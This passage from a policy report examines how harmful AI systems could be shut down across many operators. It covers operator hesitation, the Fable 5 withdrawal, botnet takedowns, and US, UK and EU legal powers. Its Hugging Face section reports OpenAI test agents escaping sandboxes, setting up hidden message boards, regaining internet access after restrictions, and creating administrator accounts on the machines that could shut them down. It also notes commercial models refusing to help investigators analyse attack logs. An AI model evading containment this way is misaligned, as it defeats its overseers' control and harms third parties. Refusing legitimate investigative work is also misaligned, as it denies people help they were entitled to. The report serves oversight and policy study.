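The operators may also see different evidence, or require different amounts of it before they act. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) distinguishes between a framework that one organisation sets for itself and a standard that all the organisations involved in an incident have adopted. If ten companies each follow their own rules on when to stop, the one that requires the most evidence can delay a complete shutdown as much as a slow engineer can.

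People may hesitate even when the expected harm justifies stopping. Second Thoughts argues that a shutdown hurts specific people, such as customers and shareholders, who will complain. Its benefits are spread over everyone and are hard to prove, because nobody sees the disaster that a successful shutdown prevented. The person who gives the order may therefore be blamed for a false alarm even if the danger was real. Waiting for one more piece of evidence is also easy to justify. In the essay's fictional example, the company's board asks engineers to investigate for 24 hours, and the AI agents use that time to spread.

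The essay bases its argument partly on the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. The board reversed its decision under pressure from staff and investors. The dispute shows how hard it can be for a board to carry out an unpopular decision, but it was not about a dangerous AI system. One reader replied that the board failed because it gave no convincing reason, and that people would support a shutdown if there were a good reason for it. Both explanations suggest that clear evidence matters.

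Clear evidence isn't always enough to make people act. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, in which a man died after his clothing caught in an escalator. For more than twenty minutes, people passed him without pressing the marked stop button, although nobody needed permission to use it. Perez also notes that stopping an escalator without good reason can injure the people on it. An operator of AI systems has to weigh the same two mistakes, failing to stop a system and stopping it needlessly, with much less certainty about what is happening.

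Operators are likely to hesitate more as more people depend on the system. If hospitals and payment services use it, the harm from stopping might be 6 instead of 2. A single operator that was certain of the danger would still stop, but one that thought it only 50% likely would not. *Can't we just unplug it?* adds that people who depend on a service have a reason to oppose its removal, which raises the question of who has to agree to a shutdown. Reducing this dependence could make the decision easier. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable.

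Time spent deciding also leaves less time to stop the sites. In the example with a 138-minute deadline, an hour of discussion leaves 78 minutes, which lowers each site's chance of stopping in time from 99% to about 93%. The chance that all ten sites stop in time falls from 90% to 46%, and for 50 sites it falls from 61% to 2%. If a single command could stop every site within a minute, the same hour would barely change the chance of meeting the deadline, although the system could keep doing harm during the discussion.

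## What past shutdowns and takedowns show

One company can withdraw an AI model from users around the world within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A month later, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last known version of a model whose agents had attacked another company, even though OpenAI controlled all the machines involved. The closest precedents for a shutdown by many independent parties are operations against botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The two operations described here took weeks or years to organise, and neither removed the harmful software permanently.

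### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a few approved partners could use it. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior US officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. Officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then held several calls, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

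Anthropic received the order to bar foreign nationals at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order came about a day after Jassy's warning.

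The two sides disagree about what happened that day. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. If Sacks is right, the government spent part of the day seeking a voluntary withdrawal.

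Public notices show roughly how long the withdrawal took. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status notice, which is timed at 12:50 am on 13 June, without a time zone. If this is UTC, the notice appeared three and a half hours after the order. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) reports that the software company Notion announced at 03:04 UTC, less than six hours after the order, that it had disabled Fable 5 in its product. Companies often post such notices after they have acted, so Anthropic may have cut off access earlier.

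The government gave its order only to Anthropic, but at least one other company, and probably three, had to help carry it out. Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Google and Microsoft probably had to act as well, because Anthropic later named them among the platforms where it still had to restore access.

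Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had less to do. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, found that requests to Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended the model, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Anthropic did not need Netlify's cooperation to stop these requests. Notion moved its customers' agents to another Claude model, Opus 4.8, so they could keep working.

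Restoring access took much longer than ending it. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's own users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In the meantime, the company reviewed Amazon's findings with the government and trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

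The withdrawal is good evidence that one order can end a service that runs at many sites. AWS's notice covered every region at once, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone had to go to a data centre. But it was an easy test, because the model did not resist and the companies cooperated. Anthropic also kept the weights, so this was not a full shutdown.

It is less clear that the withdrawal was necessary. Anthropic tested several less capable models and says they could find the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. It objected to the recall of a product it had made available to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Nolan reports that the United States had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. Foreign politicians responded by calling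 for AI systems that another government could not switch off. If countries build such systems, a single order from Washington will be able to shut down fewer AI systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI understood what had to be stopped. The agents' test environments were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. The table takes the dates of the attack itself from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's own account. The other dates come from two OpenAI publications, its August 2026 technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

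| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test run, and they decide that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken over an internal server, take it offline and cancel the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
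| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that everything using the main model's family is shut down |
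| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

More than seven weeks passed between the first observation in late May and the alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. One reason was that the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board a team had seen in May, or did not realise how important it was.

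OpenAI's response on 5 July shows how a partial stop can fail. When OpenAI rebuilt the server, it also unintentionally deleted the message board. It then restarted the tests with new restrictions, but within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. In Gruetzemacher's terms, OpenAI had contained the incident without neutralising the threat.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board, including the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

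It is not entirely clear what ended the attack, which may have been fading before Hugging Face blocked it. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but could not find out why. Hugging Face's security team then cut off network access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, four and a half days after the first.

Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them from running. Agents in OpenAI's tests kept attacking the company's internal network until 19 July and gained administrator access to a group of machines that ran their test environments. This supports the warning from Colgan and colleagues that an AI agent might compromise the computers needed to shut it down. OpenAI could still stop the tests, but it had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and it started to rebuild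 the affected machines.

Each company had part of the evidence about the source of the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the passwords after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies compared their evidence and established who was responsible within a day.

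Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events for its investigation, but they refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company instead used an open model on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. An emergency shutdown of commercial AI services could also leave investigators unable to use AI if they have no model of their own.

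OpenAI's shutdown took longer than it appears from the table. The company began stopping the tests soon after the alert on 19 July and blocked the hacking test completely the next day. On 23 July, staff reported that all work using the family of models had been shut down, and OpenAI locked away the weights. But on 25 July it stopped training and inference for the main model and others derived from it, so the earlier shutdown may not have covered everything. On 29 July it found another saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, still running.

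OpenAI describes this last checkpoint as "low-traffic" and does not connect it with any harm. But OpenAI was searching its own systems, with outside experts helping and executives following the work, and still missed a running version for several days. The essay by Second Thoughts had described a hypothetical case of this problem at OpenAI years earlier. A list of running versions across several companies would probably be harder to complete.

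Two independent parties had to act in this case. Hugging Face had to close its systems to the agents, and OpenAI had to stop them at the source. The dates for OpenAI's response come from the company's own account, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that response.

Detection took longer in an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened in June 2026 but was not noticed until August, at least a month later, and the Australian government learned of it in September. By comparison, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the actions against Hugging Face 11 days after the first one. A faster off-switch would not have sped up detection in either case.

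### Botnets and the need for many parties

A botnet resembles a harmful AI system spread over many owners' machines. The infected computers may be in almost every country, and their owners usually don't know anything is wrong. Nobody can visit them all, so investigators normally try to cut the computers off from the criminals who control them.

Conficker, a program that began to spread between Windows computers in November 2008, infected millions of them. Each infected computer used the date to calculate a list of website addresses to check for new instructions. The criminals behind it needed to register only one of these addresses to reach the infected computers. But researchers worked out the method and could calculate the same list in advance, so the organisations that manage these addresses could block them.

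The early versions of Conficker produced 250 addresses a day under a handful of endings such as .com and .org. In February 2009 Microsoft announced that it was working with security companies, several address registries and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, to block these addresses. The group became known as the Conficker Working Group. In March, researchers found a new version that would produce 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, under more than 100 endings. Most of these endings belonged to individual countries, each with its own registry and rules.

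The group therefore had less than a month to get more than 100 independent organisations to act. It largely succeeded, and 1 April passed without the criminals taking control through the new addresses. But a week later, some infected machines received an update by another route. The new version could also pass files directly from one infected computer to another, which the registries could not block.

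Conficker shows that many parties in many countries can cooperate within weeks when they share a clear deadline. Each registry's task was fairly easy, though, because blocking unused addresses cost little and disturbed few customers. A data-centre operator asked to switch off a profitable service would have more reason to refuse.

Blocking the addresses also left the program on the infected computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the criminals had abandoned the botnet. Comparing countries, they found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. Cutting off the botnet's instructions was much easier than removing every copy.

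Emotet, another botnet, spread through email, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. They used several hundred servers around the world. German investigators began work on Emotet in August 2018, and in January 2021 police and prosecutors from eight countries took over its infrastructure. Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the operation between the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine.

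The authorities switched off these servers and also redirected infected computers to servers under police control. They used this connection to send out a new version of the program, which removed Emotet on 25 April 2021. This dealt with machines that the police could never have visited. It also required them to change software on other people's computers, which raises legal questions that don't arise when a company switches off its own machines.

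Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. Another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers TrickBot had already infected. The police had removed the old network, but somebody still had the program's code and could build another. Stolen AI weights would present a similar problem.

The takedown came 29 months after the German investigation began, which suggests how long it can take to map a network that its operators are trying to hide. If the police had seized the first servers they found, the criminals could have moved the rest. The delay does not predict how long a shutdown would take in an AI emergency, because investigators also had to gather evidence for criminal cases, and the operator of a commercial AI service would already know where most of its copies were.

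### Whether anyone has stopped an AI system at several operators' sites

As of late 2026, no publicly documented case has required several independent operators to stop a harmful AI system at their own sites. The withdrawal of Fable 5 comes closest, since AWS also had to revoke access on its platform. But the developer and AWS were restricting a service that worked as they intended, and AWS acted at the developer's request. In the Hugging Face case, the agents resisted some of the restrictions on them, but a single company could stop all the agents.

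Nobody has tested how long competing companies would take to agree that a system is dangerous, or whether they would act without an order. The Conficker Working Group's cooperation is encouraging, but its members agreed from the start that the program was harmful. In the Fable 5 case, the government and the developer disagreed about whether there was even a serious problem.

The botnet cases could make an AI shutdown look harder or easier than it would be. Conficker and Emotet were small programs that ran on ordinary computers, while a large AI model needs specialised chips, so copies of it should be easier to find. But the people behind Conficker took weeks to release a version that got around the blocked addresses. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about a day after their tests resumed, so a group that needed a month to organise could be too late.

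The cases also provide little evidence about the effect of geography by itself. Fable 5 was available in many regions and Anthropic withdrew it within hours, which fits the view that control matters more than location. But there is no case of a company withdrawing a similar model from a single site, so nobody can tell how much time, if any, the extra sites added.

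## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a law written for shutting down a harmful AI system in an emergency. Officials can use laws meant for other purposes, go to court, or ask a company to shut the system down voluntarily. An order to the developer can cover many sites but fails if the developer has lost control of the system. An order to a data-centre operator stops only the machines in that operator's buildings.

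### Existing powers over developers

The European Union has the clearest power over developers. Its AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the data-analysis company ThoughtSpot, favours this kind of continuous monitoring and notes that Article 55 does not mention a kill switch.

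Article 93 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a power to order a shutdown. It allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that does not comply, by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 93 concerns the European market, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that runs in a European data centre only for customers elsewhere. It also sets no deadline for emergencies.

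The US government's quickest tool so far has been export control, which it used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. US export rules restrict who may receive a technology and treat giving it to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which is probably why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The main export-control law, from 2018, exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company has little chance of delaying an order.

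Export control is still a poor way to stop a harmful system. The order did not forbid Anthropic to run the models or serve Americans, so a company that checked its users' passports could have kept serving them. An export order might also not affect an agent that an American firm runs in the United States for its own purposes. A press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), calls the government's use of the law awkward.

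### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 to give the government a more direct power. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It binds a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that contains one;
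- it offers the system to others as a service;
- with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Homeland Security Secretary would have to update these definitions every year. As written, they could exclude a powerful new model in its first year on sale, because it would have had no revenue the year before. They also appear to exclude a model that its developer uses only internally.

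The Secretary would have to consider requiring less drastic measures in addition to the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down. The less drastic measures include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

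The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that an incident had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend;
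- unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Only the last of these requires the harm to have happened already. The order must be proportionate. The company must confirm that it has complied, and the government would then check, for example by inspecting the site. The bill sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not specify whether that court could suspend the order while it considered the case, as courts often can.

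A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest companies covered might earn about $1.4 million a day from their AI, so the larger penalty would be severe for them. But a company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, and might lose less by paying the penalty than by shutting down. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which may be a stronger threat to a company of that size than the penalty.

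According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face attack and by the Fable and Mythos models, but the bill might not have allowed an order in either case. The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test, and the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Nothing on the public record suggests that Fable 5 resisted a shutdown, hid its actions, pursued its own goal or caused harm on the required scale.

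The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, entirely rejects the idea of a compulsory off-switch. Such a switch does create a danger, since an attacker who gained control of it could interrupt services that hospitals depend on. The bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure but contains no specific rules for protecting the switch.

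Other US proposals focus on reporting. One, described by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, would give a government department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. This could help officials decide sooner, but they would still need the legal power to act.

The AI Kill Switch Act had not become law by late 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

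### American data-centre operators

The AI Kill Switch Act would put no duties on a company that only rents out space, electricity or chips. A cloud company that also sells access to an AI model, as Amazon does with Claude, could be covered by the bill if it earned enough from those sales.

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered data centre operators when a customer rented enough compute to train a very large model. The operator would have had to be able to promptly shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models. The bill would have placed a similar duty on developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The narrower law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

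An unwilling operator would probably face a court order, which Colgan and colleagues regard as the realistic route to a shutdown. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally binds the defendant and anyone acting with it. A data-centre operator that has done nothing wrong could argue that the order doesn't apply to it.

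The government could invoke the All Writs Act of 1789, which allows federal courts to issue orders that support their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed its use to make a telephone company help with surveillance. But the courts have not settled the law's limits. In 2016 Apple fought an order to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way in. A data-centre operator might object that switching off its customers' machines is a much greater burden than connecting a surveillance device.

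Courts have acted against several sites at once. In March 2011, under a federal court order and with the help of US marshals, Microsoft seized the servers that controlled the Rustock botnet from five hosting companies in seven American cities. Dutch police helped to disable others abroad. This is good evidence that one civil case can reach many operators. But Microsoft had months to prepare, and the hosting companies had little reason to defend a criminal customer. The operator of a profitable AI service might fight such an order.

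A president might also act without waiting for a court. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority, but by then the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks. An unlawful shutdown order could likewise stay in force long enough to end an emergency, if the operators obeyed it. This supports the view of Colgan and colleagues that legal obstacles matter less in a catastrophe.

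### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the country's existing cyber-security rules to data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). The rules would apply to most data centres of 1 MW or more, but to those that a company runs only for itself the threshold would be 10 MW, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. They would also cover foreign operators that provide a service in Britain, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them.

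Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted the Bill to include a shutdown power. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he says there is "no big red button" for a data centre that endangers people, the economy or infrastructure. Ministers do have a more general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations, lasting up to 30 days, that prohibit activities or take over property. They could perhaps use these to close a data centre, but they would have to write the regulations during the emergency, and the operator might be unprepared.

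Sobel's amendment deals mostly with preparation. Its text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations under which a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system there. Operators would have to:

- install the equipment needed to carry out an order;
- maintain secure communication channels with the minister;
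- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

An operator that broke these rules would commit an offence. The regulations could also allow officials themselves to close the building or turn off the machines. The minister would have to explain each shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

The proposed clause requires officials who step in to give the operator written notice of action they have already taken. The operator could then ask the High Court to reverse it or award compensation, so a legal challenge would not have to delay the shutdown. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* understates this power when it says the government would give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in court.

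A minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise relevant computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The system would also have to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An agent that one firm ran privately, like the hacking agent in the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, might not qualify even if it did enormous damage.

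Eleven MPs from several parties supported the amendment, but the Commons sent the Bill to the House of Lords without it. The government had a large majority against changes. On 16 June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a milder clause that would only have required a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

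In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called the powers a "vital safety net". The government rejected the proposal in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the government told the BBC that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or was developed elsewhere.

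This is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to stop a system that also runs abroad, but it is weaker when the system runs only in Britain. If an agent were attacking hospitals from a single data centre near London, the existence of similar models abroad would be no reason to leave it running. A British order could also contribute to a shutdown in several countries.

The government has also sought other powers that might stop some uses of AI. In the summer of 2026, ministers proposed extending Part 4 of the Bill, which concerns national-security directions, to risky suppliers. They could then order providers of essential services to add security measures, phase out a supplier's products or stop buying them, according to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The wording in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*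 (2026) also allows an order to disable equipment. A minister might use this to make a hospital disconnect a dangerous AI product.

The proposed supplier power would work less well against a data centre's customers. It covers risks from goods or services that the organisation receiving the order uses, and a colocation operator doesn't necessarily use the AI that its tenants run. The order must also allow reasonable time to comply. Ministers would have to consult the organisation and the supplier first, unless doing so would harm national security.

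On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the Bill, and that its National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

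A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and stop them from happening again. The details would follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Bill was still in the Lords in October.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that humans must always retain control over AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants other countries to accept four principles, one of which is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. This principle is for international negotiations and would not authorise anyone to shut down a data centre.

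### Network companies

A US law of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Nobody has used this power to cut a data centre off from the internet, and an AI emergency caused by an American company's mistake might not count as a state or threat of war.

The British power can be used on broader grounds. Under the Communications Act 2003, a minister who thinks it necessary for public safety or national security can direct Ofcom to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network. This could stop a carrier from serving a particular data centre. But officials would first have to identify every company that connects the site.

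Courts can also give orders to companies that manage internet addresses. In February 2010, at Microsoft's request, a federal court in Virginia ordered 277 addresses used by the Waledac botnet taken offline, before the criminals knew about the case. The order worked because one American company managed the registry for the addresses. A data centre with several independent connections has no equivalent single point of control.

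### Electricity utilities

Electricity law mainly governs the supply of electricity, not what customers do with it. US utilities can usually disconnect a customer who doesn't pay, or whose equipment might cause a fire or damage the grid. Heatmap News explains that the rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough.

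Under federal emergency powers, the Energy Secretary can order temporary changes to electricity generation and delivery during a shortage, and measures to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. An AI system that attacked the grid might justify such an order, but one that stole money or attacked hospitals probably would not, because the electricity supply would be working normally.

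Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large electricity users, requires sites of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility reduce their supply when the grid is so short of power that it has to cut customers off. Utilities will therefore have the equipment to disconnect many new AI campuses, but the law allows them to use it only in a grid emergency.

Before the grid operator cuts customers off, the Texas law lets it tell a large site to reduce its demand or run on its backup generators. Either response helps a grid that is short of electricity, but switching to generators would leave a harmful AI system running at full speed.

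State lawmakers could extend the law to AI emergencies by adding a new reason for disconnection and naming an official who could order it. This would cost little for sites that already have the equipment. The extended law would not cover sites below 75 MW or sites that generate all their own power.

### Orders across borders

A government can usually give orders only to companies within its jurisdiction, but those companies may control machines abroad. If an American developer runs copies of its model in England, an American judge can order the developer to shut them down, because the order is addressed to the company. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 had worldwide effects for the same reason.

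The location of a server can be a misleading guide to who can shut down an AI system. TechRadar gives the example of a European company that moves its AI work to a data centre in Frankfurt, but whose application still uses a model hosted elsewhere. A German order to the data centre could stop the application but not the model. The company that can stop the model might be in California, outside the reach of German officials, although the European Commission could put pressure on it through the AI Act.

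If a foreign company controls the machines, the usual route is a request to its government. These requests are often slow. A 2013 review for President Obama found that foreign requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. Countries that have joined the Convention on Cybercrime keep contact points available 24 hours a day for urgent cases. But the convention deals mainly with preserving and sharing evidence, and doesn't oblige a country to switch off a data centre at another government's request.

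Britain may seek direct powers over foreign companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a clause proposed in October would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. This appears to be the same amendment that Telecompaper describes in milder terms. The proposed directions about risky suppliers could also require an organisation to act outside the United Kingdom. Britain could enforce such demands only against companies with British offices or customers.

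Cross-border orders also give other countries a reason to avoid foreign suppliers. ITPro cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American services, in which 74% of businesses worried about losing access to cloud services. Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo and has a similar commercial interest, told ITPro that dependence on foreign technology already gives other governments a kill switch over Britain's infrastructure.

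### One system at three sites

Suppose an American developer's AI system runs on rented machines in Virginia, Texas and England. Each site has a different operator, a company based in that state or country. The system starts breaking into hospitals' computers, and none of the three companies will act without an order.

The number of orders depends mostly on whether the developer can still stop the system. The table applies to a case that meets the conditions of each bill. In it, "the British clause" means Sobel's and Clement-Jones's proposals together.

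| Law | If the developer can stop all the copies | If the developer has lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | One US court order to the developer | US court orders to the Virginia and Texas operators, and a British court order or emergency regulations for the English one |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One order from the Homeland Security Secretary to the developer | The same orders as under present law |
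| British clause | One US court order to the developer, with a British direction as a backup for the English site | US court orders to the Virginia and Texas operators, and a British direction to the English one |
| Both | One order from the Homeland Security Secretary, with a British direction as a backup | US court orders to the Virginia and Texas operators, and a British direction to the English one |

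If the developer still has control, the second and third sites don't require additional orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would replace a court case with a decision by one official, which should save time. An export-control order might also work, but only if the developer responded as Anthropic did and withdrew the system from everyone.

If the developer has lost control, each operator needs a separate order. One judge might issue the orders for both American operators if the court has jurisdiction over both companies, as in the Rustock case. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help, because its orders go to the provider of the AI system and not to the companies that own the buildings. Even with both bills in force, shutting down the two American sites would depend on the courts. A rule like the one in California's vetoed bill would at least ensure that those operators had a working switch when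 the order arrived.

If the English site were in Germany instead, the European Commission could also ask the developer to withdraw the model, and could fine it for refusing, which would add an option to the first column. The second column would still require an order to the German operator under German law.

Suppose the judge issues the American orders on the first day, but the British government needs three days to prepare emergency regulations. If each site does a third of the harm and stopped copies stay off, two-thirds of the harm ends on the first day. But if the English copies can restart the others, the attacks could continue until the third day. The British clause might then end the attacks two days sooner, although it applies to only one of the three sites.

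An operator might also defy its order. The authorities could order the utilities to cut power to the sites, but that would take three more orders in three legal systems, and backup power could keep the machines running. They would do better to enforce the original order by sending officers into the building, as the US marshals did in 2011. All of these orders have to name a company and a place, so none would cover a fourth site that nobody had reported.

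## What an authority would need to know about sites and chips

An authority can order a shutdown only at a site it can name. Before an emergency, it would need to know at least six things about each site:

- where it is;
- which company operates it;
- how many AI chips it holds, and of what type;
- which customers use those chips;
- which models run on them;
- whom to call at any hour, and whether that person can switch the machines off.

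Someone already knows each of these facts, but one company rarely knows them all. The utility knows how much electricity a site uses, the operator knows who rents the racks, and the tenant knows which model it runs.

| Fact | Who knows it | What governments collect or plan to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Location and operator | Operator, utility, planning office | EU: yearly energy reports from sites of 500 kW or more; Finland: a proposed register |
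| Number and type of chips | Chip owner, manufacturer | Malaysia: planned disclosure of imports; US: licences for some exports |
| Customers | Whoever rents out the machines | US: ownership checks on some customers of foreign data centres |
| Models running | Developer, customer | EU: notice that a large model exists, but not a list of its sites |
| Contact | Operator | EU: company contact details under its cyber-security directive, NIS2 |

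### What governments collect today

The rules about buildings mostly serve energy policy. The EU's yearly reports go into a database on energy efficiency, and DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* describes plans for more disclosure of the same kind. An authority can get a site's address from a yearly energy report, but can't use it to find out what is running there at a given moment.

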